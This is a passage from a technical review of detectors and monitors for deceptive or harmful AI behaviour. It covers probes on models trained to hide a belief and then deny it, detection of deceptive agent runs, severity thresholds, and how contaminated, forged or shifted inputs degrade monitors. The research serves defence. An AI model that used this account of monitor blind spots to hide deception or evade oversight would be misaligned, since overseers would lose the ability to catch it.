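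In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and tested probes on them. The models' conflict was visible because they mentioned the secret in their written reasoning and then denied it in their answers. The table gives median results for three detectors that don't read this reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.50.

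| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Classifier based on unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

So even an explicit conflict doesn't guarantee detection. The detectors seem to have failed for different reasons. The instruction-pair probe and the unrelated-questions classifier also did badly when researchers prompted a model to keep the gender secret instead of training it to, so the problem was probably this kind of lie rather than the training. The "did you lie?" probe did well on the prompted version, which suggests that training changed the activations it relied on.

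A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82. It had an unfair advantage, because Cooney and colleagues kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the belief.

### From ranking to alarms

*AgentDecept* defines deception as a report that materially misleads the user, given what the agent had already seen and done. This definition avoids the question of what the agent believes. The false-statement probe in *AgentDecept* has an AUROC of 0.979 but catches only 18.9% of deceptive runs at a 1% false positive rate.

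Zhang and colleagues also combined it with probes for concealment and evasive wording, raising an alarm if any of the three passed its threshold. The AUROC fell to 0.943, and the combined detector caught 17.9% of deceptive runs at 1%, 35.9% at 2% and 74.4% at 5%. Of the 39 deceptive runs, 37 involved false statements, so the test provides very little evidence about omissions.

The false alarms are probably less of a burden than the rates per turn suggest. If the AUROC of 0.979 compares whole runs, a random honest run outscores a random deceptive one only 2.1% of the time. Every honest run above the 1% threshold outscores the 81% of deceptive runs below it, so at most 2.6% of honest runs are above it. If false alarms were independent across turns, about 15% of 16-turn honest runs would have at least one. The false alarms would therefore have to be concentrated in a few honest runs, which an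 operator could review as a group.

Zhang and colleagues fed finished transcripts from Gemini models into a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations rather than Gemini's. The method can therefore be used on models whose internals are secret, but it can only find signs of deception that are present in the transcript, not a conflict inside the model that wrote it.

An error in setting the threshold can by itself distort a detector's reported performance. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and after they corrected it the figure fell to 73.2%.

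### How well do deception signals transfer?

Many cases of successful transfer count in favour of these probes. Anthropic's probes predicted behaviour that their training texts never mentioned. In *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026), a probe trained on lies about one of geography, science or history had an AUROC of 1.000 on the other two. However, each subject had only 12 facts, and *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned the format of the lies.

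Detectors also seem to work better on larger models. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters and found that all four of their detectors, including the one that reads written reasoning, tended to work better on more capable models. The models in those tests were told to lie, so the results don't establish that the trend extends to lies that models learn in training.

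More varied training data fixes some failures, but variety alone isn't enough. Jayabahu cites work by Kumar (2026) in which adding examples in varied styles fixed a probe trained on too narrow a set. But Moustafa and colleagues found that a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was not the best training set for any of their four tests. When Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied instructions of Natarajan and colleagues, median balanced accuracy on instructed lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

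A plausible explanation is that new examples help when they separate deception from something that accompanied it in the old examples. In Jayabahu's game, conversations with rivals did this by separating the truth from the answer the game called for. Adding more kinds of lies may not remove such an overlap.

How much transfer a developer needs depends on how they use the detector. Cooney and colleagues think that probes could still contribute to an audit that combines many sources of evidence, where a moderate signal is useful even if it tracks general misbehaviour more than lying. But they think current detectors are far from being able to show, with at least 95% probability, that a model does not believe it has a particular goal.

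## What breaks when harm comes in degrees?

Some threats divide cleanly into two classes. A stop sign either has the attacker's sticker on it or doesn't. Many other harms come in degrees. Requests about computer security range from questions about firewalls, through questions about known vulnerabilities, to demands for a working attack, and somebody has to draw a policy line across that range. Inputs just above the line count as harmful and inputs just below it as benign, although they are nearly identical.

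### One detector, four test sets

Suppose severity is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as harmful under the policy. A detector's score equals the severity plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The table shows how this detector performs on test sets that cover different parts of the range. Half the examples in each set are harmful.

| Severities in the test set | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | Lowest possible error rate |
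|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 and above 0.9 | 0.999 | 98% | 1.3% |
| Below 0.3 and above 0.7 | 0.99 | 81% | 5% |
| The full range, 0 to 1 | 0.92 | 40% | 16% |
| Only 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.75 | 9% | 32% |

The detector is the same in every row, but its measured accuracy depends on how many test cases lie near the line between harmful and harmless, where errors are unavoidable. The scores of inputs with severities of 0.49 and 0.51 have a total variation distance of only 0.04, so any rule that uses this score to tell them apart is wrong at least 48% of the time.

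A threshold chosen on the extremes also fails on the full range. A threshold of 0.52 gives a 1% FPR on the extremes but flags 14% of benign inputs on the full range. Reducing that to 1% requires a threshold of 0.81.

| Severity of the input | Chance of an alarm, threshold 0.52 | Chance of an alarm, threshold 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 27% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 66% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 67% |
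| 1.0 | 99% | 82% |

The higher threshold makes the detector miss 18% of the very worst inputs, only because so many benign inputs lie just below the line.

Reducing a detector's noise also helps less when there is no gap between harmless and harmful cases. Halving the noise cuts the lowest possible error rate from 16% to 8% on the full range, but from 1.3% to less than 0.001% on the extremes.

### Spectrum bias

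Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces the idea to Ransohoff and Feinstein, who warned in 1978 that a clinical study can misrepresent a test if the study includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. A pregnancy test would look more accurate at an antenatal clinic, where most women are either clearly pregnant or accompanying someone who is, than in the wider community, where some women are in the first days of pregnancy.

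Their explanation matches the worked example. A trait such as blood glucose varies continuously and every measurement has some error, so people whose true value is close to the cut-off are the most likely to get a wrong result. They simulated two populations in which 20% of people had the disease. The same test had a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 5% when the trait followed a single bell curve, and a TPR of 98% and an FPR of 1% when the trait formed two widely spaced humps.

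Correcting for how common the disease is doesn't solve the problem. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a doctor choosing a test for bacterial infections, which 10% of the doctor's patients have. The error rates from one study, which compared hospital patients who had infections with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, imply that 78% of positive results would be correct, while those from a study of the general population imply only 50%.

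Severity can have the same effect in an experiment. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* describes a laboratory test of police officers trained to recognise drug impairment. For every drug given at two doses, the officers were worse at spotting people who had taken the lower dose.

AI researchers often remove the middle of the range to get clear labels. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to grade the stakes of each conversation from 1 to 10. Conversations graded 4 to 7, and any whose grade GPT-4o was unsure of, were removed from both the training and the test data. The probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, but the best one caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% FPR, and the best language model in the comparison caught 55%. Those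 figures would probably be lower with the middle grades included. In the worked example, putting back the middle 40% of the range cuts the TPR from 81% to 40%.

*MHSafeEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI counsellors, has a similar limitation. It compares a language model's severity ratings with the verdicts of two experts, but leaves out the 9% to 10% of dialogues that an expert called neutral. The model caught 91.5% to 95.2% of harmful responses, counting only cases the experts could decide.

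### What learning theory means by a margin

Learning theorists have a way of measuring how many inputs are hard to classify. Let η(x) be the probability that an input with features x is harmful. The rule with the fewest errors flags an input when η(x) is above ½. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, use a margin assumption, which limits how many inputs have an η close to ½:

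P(0 < |η(X) − ½| ≤ t) ≤ C·t^α for every t > 0

With α = 0 there is no restriction. A larger α means fewer doubtful inputs, and α = ∞ means η always stays at least some fixed distance from ½. In the worked example, about 10% of inputs from the full range have a probability of harm between 40% and 60% given their scores, compared with only 0.6% of inputs from the extremes. Both cases have α = 1, because halving the width of that band roughly halves the share of inputs in it, but C is much smaller on the extremes.

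The assumption determines how quickly a detector can learn. A trained detector disagrees with the best rule only where its estimate of η is off by at least the distance from η to ½. Each disagreement raises the probability of error by |2η − 1|, which is small near ½. If the estimates are off by at most δ, the extra error is at most 2C·δ^(1+α). Halving δ halves this bound when α = 0 and quarters it when α = 1.

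*Risk bounds for statistical learning* uses a simpler condition, that |2η − 1| is at least h for every input. For rules with VC dimension V and n training examples, the worst-case extra error is about √(V/n) when h = 0 and V/n when h = 1, up to constants and logarithms. With V = 100 and n = 10,000, these rates are 0.1 and 0.01.

A margin in this sense doesn't make the detector accurate. If η were 0.4 or 0.6 for every input, α would be infinite and learning would be fast, but the best rule would still be wrong 40% of the time. A continuum of harm makes the best possible detector worse, though a developer may still get close to it.

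### When one threshold is still optimal

The detector in the worked example is the most powerful test based on its score, even on the full range, where it catches only 40% of harmful inputs at a 1% FPR. This follows from the Karlin–Rubin theorem, which applies when harm has one ordered severity s and the score has a monotone likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is monotone if, for any two severities s < s′, p(x|s′)/p(x|s) never falls as the score x rises.

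Under that condition, raising an alarm above a threshold is uniformly most powerful. No other test that keeps the chance of a false alarm below a given level for every benign severity is more likely to catch an input of any harmful severity.

The result also holds for averages over many severities. Take two scores x < x′, a benign severity s and a harmful severity s′. The condition implies

p(x′|s′)·p(x|s) ≥ p(x|s′)·p(x′|s)

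The inequality still holds after averaging both sides over any mix of harmful and benign severities. The likelihood ratio of the whole harmful class to the whole benign class therefore never falls as the score rises, so a threshold on the score is optimal by the Neyman-Pearson lemma. An operator can choose a threshold rule without knowing the mix of severities, but must know the mix to set the threshold.

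The theorem's limit on false alarms is stricter than an ordinary FPR because it applies at every benign severity, not just on average. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 1% for an input at the line, the threshold in the worked example would have to be 0.97. The detector would then catch only about 20% of harmful inputs.

Normal noise with constant variance satisfies the condition, but heavy-tailed noise may not. If the noise has a t distribution, an extremely high score is mostly noise, so as the score increases, the likelihood ratio rises and then falls back towards 1. Some lower scores are then stronger evidence of harm than the highest ones.

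When there are several kinds of harm, usually no test is uniformly most powerful. Suppose a detector has two independent scores, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on benign inputs. Fraud raises the mean of the first score by 3, and weapons requests raise the mean of the second by 3. All the rules below have a 1% false positive rate.

| Rule | Fraud caught | Weapons requests caught |
|---|---|---|
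| First score is high | 75% | 1% |
| Second score is high | 1% | 75% |
| Sum of the scores is high | 42% | 42% |
| Either score is high, with equal shares of the false alarms | 67% | 67% |
| Either score is high, with 90% of the false alarms given to fraud | 74% | 47% |

No rule is best for both harms, so someone has to decide how much detection of one to give up to detect more of the other. The same choice arises with different kinds of deception.

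*Iris Content Guard* (2026), a filter for conversations with AI systems, flags a request when the highest of its 14 category scores passes a threshold. At a threshold that flagged no more than 5% of safe requests, it caught 78.6% of harmful ones. That overall figure can hide large differences between categories. This rule also treats equal scores as equally good reasons to flag a request, whatever the category.

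### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that check whether a prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash seeks help with a cyberattack. They consider this domain hard because harmful prompts closely resemble common, valuable requests from people defending computer systems. For example, they treat asking how attackers exploited a vulnerability in the 2017 Equifax breach as legitimate, but asking how to carry out an SQL injection attack as harmful.

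The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected reads the activations at a middle layer of the model. A small neural network transforms each token's activations, and ten attention heads compute weighted averages over windows of ten tokens. The probe's score comes from the highest-scoring window, so harmless text elsewhere in a long prompt can't dilute the score of a short harmful passage. They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data.

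The threshold minimises a weighted sum of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security requests. But the validation data contained no legitimate security requests, so only ordinary prompts and attacks determined the threshold. This resembles setting a threshold on the extremes in the worked example, and the test results show a similar rise in false alarms on borderline prompts.

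| Test prompts | Selected probe | Same design, missed attacks weighted 1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | Gemini 2.5 Pro as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Short legitimate security requests flagged | 6.7% | 2.0% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Multi-turn legitimate security conversations flagged | 11.5% | 1.6% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 16.7% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
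| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.3% | 39.4% | 13.5% | 20.9% |

The selected probe flagged legitimate security prompts about 10 to 16 times as often as ordinary ones. The samples were small (the percentages match 10 of 149 short requests and 7 of 61 conversations), so the true rate for conversations could be from about 5% to 22%. But two much larger classifiers show the same pattern, which suggests the problem comes more from overlap between the classes, or from their labels, than from the probe's design.

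Reducing the weight on missed attacks from 5 to 1 cut false alarms on security prompts to 2% or less, but the probe then missed nearly twice as many short attacks. Each threshold is meant to be best for its own set of weights, and the data don't determine which weights are right. Kramár and colleagues accept occasional false alarms on security work to avoid missing attacks. That is reasonable if an alarm leads to a second check, but less so if it blocks the request. The problem would hardly show in the overall FPR, as with *IDEA*'s false alarms on unusual screens. If 1% of benign prompts were short security requests, the overall FPR would be only 0.76%.

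They also tested a cascade, in which the probe classifies prompts with very high or low scores and a language model classifies the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. A second classifier helps near the line only if its mistakes differ from the first's. In the worked example, averaging two scores with independent noise lowers the error rate from 16% to 11%, but if both scores had the same noise, averaging them would not change the error rate.

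### Do people agree on where the line is?

More checking can't settle a case if people disagree about the correct answer. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) argue in *PluriHarms* that safety datasets contain too many clearly harmful or clearly harmless prompts, and built a set of 150 prompts concentrated between the two. A hundred people in the United States rated every prompt from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The raters disagreed most about prompts designed to have severities between 0.4 and 0.8.

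With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, binary labels from the safety model WildGuard were off by 0.403 on average on these prompts, slightly worse than random guesses at 0.386. Using WildGuard's probability instead of its label reduced the error to 0.364. Giving GPT-4.1 examples of the same person's ratings reduced its error from 0.263 to 0.196. Some of the disagreement is therefore predictable, and averaging it away as noise would discard information.

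People may agree on which harms are worse but disagree on where to draw the line between harmful and safe. In *DisaBench* (2026), four annotators rated prompts about disability. They ranked the categories of harm almost identically (a correlation of 0.99), but their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4. Annotators agreed much less when they had to label a model's response harmful or safe, with an average kappa of 0.31 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The high correlation is for category averages, so it doesn't show that annotators would rank individual prompts in the same order.

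Disagreement between labelers also limits how accurate any detector can appear. Suppose the labels in the worked example come from people who judge severity with normal noise of 0.2 and then apply the 0.5 threshold. Two of these people would disagree on 22% of inputs, which gives a kappa of 0.55. Even a detector that measured true severity exactly would differ from one person's labels on 16% of inputs.

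*Paved with True Intents* (2026) also reports a kappa of 0.55, for human labels on prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. Replacing the original labels with human ones in training raised the mean F1 score only from 0.800 to 0.811. (F1 combines the TPR with the share of alarms that are correct.) Averaging labels from more annotators will help if their mistakes are random, but if they apply different policies, it only produces a compromise that none of them may hold.

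### Predicting severity instead of a class

One remedy is to train a detector to estimate severity and let each operator choose a threshold. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) does this with five ordered safety levels, which its model converts into a continuous risk score. Ding, Li and colleagues (*FlexGuard*, 2026) tested whether such scores help when the policy changes. They sorted 4,000 prompts and responses into five tiers, from benign to extreme, and defined three policies. The strict policy allows only the benign tier, the moderate one also allows low severity, and the loose one allows everything below high severity.

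| Detector, tested on prompts | F1, strict | F1, moderate | F1, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, trained on classes | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| WildGuard, trained on classes | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 |
| *FlexGuard*, trained on severity | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |

Each detector had a separate threshold for each policy, chosen on validation data. Ding and colleagues attribute the falling scores to detectors that can't adapt, but part of the fall comes from the metric, because half of the test items are harmful under the strict policy and only a quarter under the loose one. If a detector had a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 15% under both policies, its F1 would still fall from 85 to 74. Comparing detectors under the same policy avoids this problem, and *FlexGuard* has a clear lead under the loose policy.

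The gain seems to come from information about severity rather than from a continuous output. When Ding and colleagues trained the same base model on continuous scores constructed from safe and unsafe labels, its average F1 on prompts was 64.6, compared with 64.3 when trained on the labels themselves. The full method, which uses severity scores from a language model and then reinforcement learning, reached 81.8.

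The old policy line still affects those training scores because the method compresses the scores of items labelled safe into the range 0 to 40 and those of items labelled unsafe into 40 to 100. Two items that the language model rated 30 therefore end up at 12 and 58 if their original labels differ. This slightly improved agreement with human ratings, but it creates an artificial gap at the original annotators' boundary between safe and unsafe.

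The severity ratings are also more reliable for ordering items than for placing them in tiers. The language model's ratings correlated above 0.8 with the order of the human tiers, but before the adjustment they matched the exact tier for only 70% of prompts and 63% of responses. An operator who uses fixed cut-offs such as 20, 40 and 60 may therefore apply a different policy from the one intended. Ding and colleagues also offer the safer option of setting the threshold on a small sample labelled under the operator's own policy.

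A detector that predicts severity still makes errors near whatever cutoff the operator chooses. On public benchmarks with a fixed cutoff, *FlexGuard* had an average F1 of 84.0 on prompts, compared with 84.4 for the best competitor.

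## How much error in the assumed distributions can a test tolerate?

The Neyman-Pearson lemma gives the best test for distinguishing two distributions that are known exactly, but nobody knows the distributions of real activations or scores that well. Robust statistics is the study of tests and estimates whose assumptions are nearly right. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, called a procedure robust if small deviations from the assumed model hardly affect its performance. In particular, a few bad observations should never outweigh all the others.

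There are two standard ways to define a "nearly right" distribution. In the contamination model, the true benign distribution is (1 − ε)p₀ + εh, where p₀ is the assumed (or nominal) distribution and h can be any distribution. With ε = 1%, 99% of the data follow the nominal distribution and the rest might be logging errors or text in an unfamiliar language. The total-variation neighbourhood contains every distribution whose total-variation distance from p₀ is at most ε, so no event's probability is off by more than ε. This set is larger because it allows a rare kind of input to disappear completely, while contamination can reduce that input's probability only slightly.

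### One bad value among a hundred

Suppose a monitor collects 100 independent observations from an AI agent. Each is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0 if the agent is benign and 0.5 if it is harmful. The log-likelihood ratio of an observation x is 0.5x − 0.125, which averages 0.125 for a harmful agent, so the expected evidence for harm from 100 observations is 12.5.

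One corrupted observation of −25 contributes about −12.6 to the log-likelihood ratio, which cancels all the accumulated evidence of harm. Such a value is obviously an error, since it is practically impossible under either distribution. But it is even less likely under the harmful distribution than under the benign one, so it counts as overwhelming evidence that the agent is benign.

Clipping limits the damage by replacing any log-likelihood ratio above 0.745 with 0.745, and any below −0.745 with −0.745. These are the right limits for 1% contamination. The table compares the two tests, each with a threshold that gives a 1% FPR on clean data.

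| Observations replaced by −25 | TPR of the likelihood-ratio test | TPR of the clipped test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 55% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 98.8% |
| 5 | Under 0.1% | 95% |
| 10 | Under 0.1% | 75% |

Clipping lowers the expected evidence against a harmful agent from 12.5 to 10.7, which barely reduces detection. Bringing that evidence down to zero now takes about 13 corrupted observations.

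### Huber's theorem

Huber proved that a clipped test has the best worst-case performance for both kinds of neighbourhood. The proof uses the least favourable pair of distributions, meaning the benign and harmful distributions in their respective neighbourhoods that are hardest to tell apart.

In the example, the least favourable benign distribution keeps 99% of the nominal one and puts the other 1% on values above 1.74, where the log-likelihood ratio exceeds 0.745. It spreads that 1% so that the likelihood ratio between the two least favourable distributions equals the clipping limit throughout this region. The least favourable harmful distribution does the same at the other end. The worst contamination therefore consists of plausible values, which no test can recognise as errors, rather than implausible ones like −25.

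For any level below the upper limit, every distribution in the benign neighbourhood gives the clipped ratio at least 99% of its nominal probability of falling below that level. The least favourable distribution gives exactly 99%, so no other member produces high ratios more often. The same argument works in reverse for the harmful neighbourhood, and both results carry over to sums of independent observations. The clipped test therefore has its highest FPR and lowest TPR at the least favourable pair. It is also the ordinary likelihood-ratio test for that pair, so by the Neyman-Pearson lemma no other test with the same FPR on that pair has a higher TPR.

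The test is minimax in the sense that it has the best guaranteed performance over the two neighbourhoods. With 1% contamination, the monitor can keep its FPR at or below 1% and its TPR at or above about 98%, whatever the contaminating data look like.

### When no test can work

With enough contamination, a benign agent and a harmful one can produce identical data. This happens when some distribution is at least (1 − ε)p₀ and at least (1 − ε)p₁ everywhere. The larger of the two densities at each point adds up to 1 + TV, so such a distribution exists if (1 − ε)(1 + TV) is at most 1, which is the same as

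ε/(1 − ε) ≥ TV

The total variation distance (TV) for a single observation in the example is 0.197, so the limit is about 16%. Beyond this limit, more observations don't help. For total-variation neighbourhoods, the limit is half the TV, or about 10%.

As ε approaches 16%, the clipping limits shrink towards zero, and the test ends up counting how many observations are above 0.25, the midpoint between the two means. On clean data, this test still detects about 95% of harmful agents at a 1% FPR. A test that protects against nearly the maximum contamination can therefore still perform well on clean data here, but only because there are 100 observations.

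Most AI safety detectors classify one input at a time, and clipping can't help them much because an extreme score can trigger only one alarm. For the detector with d′ = 3, the two classes become indistinguishable only at 46% contamination, but a limit on false alarms fails at much lower contamination. If 0.5% of benign inputs could have any score, the operator must raise the threshold to keep the worst-case FPR at 1%, and the guaranteed TPR falls from 75% to 66%. At 1% contamination, no fixed threshold can meet that limit. The operator would have to ignore some of the highest scores at random, which lowers the guaranteed TPR to 46%. Calibration on recent benign inputs accounts for contamination that is already present, so the operator accepts this loss only to protect against contamination that arrives later.

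### Breakdown points

Contamination can also distort the means and covariances that a developer estimates before testing. The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of the data that, if replaced, can move the estimate arbitrarily far. *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (2024) credits the concept to Hampel in 1968 and the finite-sample version to Donoho and Huber in 1983.

Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, give the example of five length measurements (6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28) and suppose that somebody records the fourth as 63.1.

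| Estimate | Correct data | With the error | Breakdown point for large samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.29 | 17.65 | 0% |
| Median | 6.28 | 6.28 | 50% |
| Standard deviation | 0.035 | 25.41 | 0% |
| Median absolute deviation, times 1.4826 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 50% |

The error is also hard to detect using the mean and standard deviation, because it pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation. It is only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean. No value in a set of five measurements can be further away than that, so a rule that flags values more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean would never flag anything. The same error is 1,277 median absolute deviations from the median.

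The same masking affects the Mahalanobis distance. In Rousseeuw and Hubert's data on the body and brain weights of 28 animal species, three dinosaurs inflate the estimated covariance so much that their distances look unremarkable. Their distances become large when the covariance is estimated from the most tightly grouped subset of the data. But that method works best with more than five examples per dimension, and Rousseeuw and Hubert recommend other methods above about 20 dimensions. Activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so SPECTRE had to compress them first.

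A high breakdown point means only that an estimate can't become arbitrarily bad. If 40% of the data are contaminated and the contaminated points all lie on one side, the median of otherwise normal data still moves by almost a full standard deviation. A high breakdown point also doesn't make thresholds accurate, as the false alarms from *UMD*'s first variant showed.

### Choosing the amount of contamination

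Huber's test needs a value for ε, and *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) notes that nobody can estimate it when the contaminating distribution is unspecified, since contaminating data may look just like ordinary data. A cautious developer might choose a value that is slightly too high, but *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) shows that even a small error in ε can greatly increase the number of samples the test needs.

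Their example has three possible outcomes. Each of the first two is about as common under one hypothesis as under the other, and the third occurs only under one of them. Suppose a harmful agent produces this third, revealing outcome once in 50,000 observations and a benign agent never does. If the TV neighbourhoods have a radius of 1 in 100,000, contamination can make the revealing outcome equally common for both agents, and the test must then rely on small differences in the other two outcomes. If the radius is 20% smaller, the revealing outcome still carries some information, and the test needs roughly 60 times fewer observations according to their formulas.

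Underestimating contamination can be worse. Suppose the developer designs the test for the smaller radius but the true contamination matches the larger one. The test still counts the revealing outcome as evidence of harm, even though a contaminated benign agent produces it just as often. The total drifts towards "harmful" as data accumulates, so a false alarm eventually becomes almost certain.

These are worst cases. Vallinayagam and colleagues also prove that very low contamination changes the required number of observations by at most a constant factor. For the two bell curves with means 0 and 0.5, this result covers contamination up to about 0.7%. They prove that seeing all the data before choosing which to corrupt helps an adversary only as much as a slightly higher ε would. They also derive least favourable distributions for data that are selectively missing, as when a logging system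 drops some outputs.

The kind of neighbourhood matters too. *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (Gül, 2026) extends Huber's total-variation result to allow a different radius for each class. This suits detectors, because developers usually know much more about benign data than about harmful data. Gül also proves that whenever a minimax test exists for finite samples, it is the same as the one derived for unlimited data.

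A minimax robust test doesn't always exist. For neighbourhoods based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence (the average log-likelihood ratio between two distributions), *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Likelihood Ratio Test* (Gül, 2026) derives tests that are optimal only in how fast their error rates fall as the number of observations grows. A claim of minimax robustness for these neighbourhoods therefore guarantees nothing about a monitor with 100 observations.

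### Data that arrive over time

A monitor that checks its evidence after every observation of an agent has many chances to raise a false alarm. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) adapts Huber's test to this situation.

If the clipped ratio always lies between c′ and c″, moving the benign distribution by ε in TV can raise the ratio's average by at most ε(c″ − c′). Saha and Ramdas divide each clipped ratio by its nominal benign average plus this amount, so the result averages at most 1 for every benign distribution in the neighbourhood. They then multiply these results together as data arrive. By Ville's inequality, the product has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 when the data are benign, even if the contamination at each step depends on everything that came before.

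In the example with means 0 and 0.5, an ordinary sequential likelihood-ratio test with the same 1% limit needs about 37 observations to detect a harmful agent. A robust version designed to tolerate 1% contamination needs about 45 when the data are uncontaminated. In Saha and Ramdas's simulations with occasional extreme values, the robust product stayed low on contaminated benign data, while the ordinary product fluctuated erratically.

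Their test still assumes that contamination at every step is at most ε. An attacker who corrupts many observations in a row violates this assumption. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) makes this point about public leaderboards that rank AI models by users' votes. A forged vote is a certain win, so a per-step limit allows it only if ε is at least one half. At that level, the benign neighbourhood includes every possible win rate, so no valid test can do better than raising alarms at random.

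Khosravi and Huo instead calculate how many corrupted votes a claim can withstand. Their test multiplies a factor for each vote, and a cap on the factors limits how much evidence one forged vote can add. The number of forged votes a claim can withstand is its surplus evidence divided by this limit. Suppose one model wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons, with factors of 1.1 for a win and 0.9 for a loss. At 95% confidence, the claim that this model is better withstands 126 forged votes but only 60 altered ones, because turning a loss into a win changes the evidence about twice as much as adding a forged win.

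On 1.8 million real votes from Chatbot Arena, the ranking of clearly separated models withstood about 2,000 forged votes. The method doesn't require guessing ε, since readers can judge whether an attack of that size is plausible. A monitor that combines many observations could likewise report how many forged observations each alarm would withstand.

Minimax tests are designed for the hardest case, so they also waste evidence when the real one is easier. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) drops the harmful model. Its test assumes a benign distribution over a finite number of outcomes and checks for any distribution more than ε away from it in TV. It learns the right clipped ratio from past observations. As the allowed false alarm rate shrinks, its average detection time approaches the best possible for whatever distribution is producing the data.

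But learning can take a lot of data. With ten outcomes and 1,000 observations, their bound on the expected loss of evidence is about 49 units of log-likelihood, while an alarm at the 1% level requires 4.6. The test also flags any large enough change, harmful or not, and it needs many observations from the same source. It therefore doesn't contradict Pichler and colleagues' impossibility result, which concerns data with infinitely many possible values.

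### Harm outside the neighbourhood

Every method except the leaderboard method starts from a nominal model that somebody has to justify. Huber assumed that the nominal distributions were known exactly. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2021) explains why a developer can't just use the observed data instead. If no value appears in both the benign and harmful samples, every observed value has a likelihood ratio of zero or infinity, and Huber's construction gives no meaningful test.

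A model that looks nearly right can also be far from the true distribution in TV. In the earlier example with 768 heavy-tailed activations, 25% of benign inputs exceeded a threshold that 1% should exceed under the normal model. The TV distance between the two distributions is therefore at least 0.24, although their means and covariances are identical, and a neighbourhood of radius 1% around the normal model would not contain the true distribution. TV neighbourhoods are also unsuited to an attacker who shifts every input slightly, because they limit how many inputs change, not how far each one moves.

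A new kind of harm can be even further from the expected harmful distribution. If harmful scores centre on −3 when the developer expected +3, the TV distance between the expected and actual harmful distributions is 0.997. The benign distribution is only 0.87 from the expected harmful one, so a neighbourhood large enough to include the new harm would also include the benign distribution, and no test could guarantee to detect the new harm.

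## What breaks when an adversary moves inputs into the overlap?

Huber's test limits the damage from a small share of arbitrary data, but an adversary can instead change every harmful input slightly. The detector with d′ = 3 and a threshold of 2.33 has an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 75%. Replacing 1% of harmful inputs with arbitrary ones can reduce the TPR only to 74%. Lowering every harmful score by a tenth of a standard deviation reduces it to 72%, and lowering them all by a full standard deviation reduces it to 37%.

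The full shift has a total variation distance of 0.38, so a neighbourhood of radius 1% is far too small to cover it. Contamination can produce a score of a million, which no small shift can do.

The two kinds of attack also call for different remedies. *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2024) studies data in which an adversary has replaced a share ε of the points with arbitrary values and moved the rest by ρ on average. If the variance is at most 1 in every direction, the unavoidable error in an estimated mean is about √ε + ρ, ignoring constants, so replacing 1% of the data does roughly as much harm as an average shift of 0.1. A developer can filter out some of the arbitrary points, but if every point has moved a little, there is nothing to filter, and the shifted data is the best available estimate of the distribution.

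### Pairing benign inputs with harmful ones

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, calculated how much bounded shifts in the inputs raise the lowest possible error. Their adversary can move any input, benign or harmful, by up to ε. If a benign input and a harmful one are at most 2ε apart, the adversary can move both to the same point. A detector must then give both the same verdict, so it gets at least one wrong.

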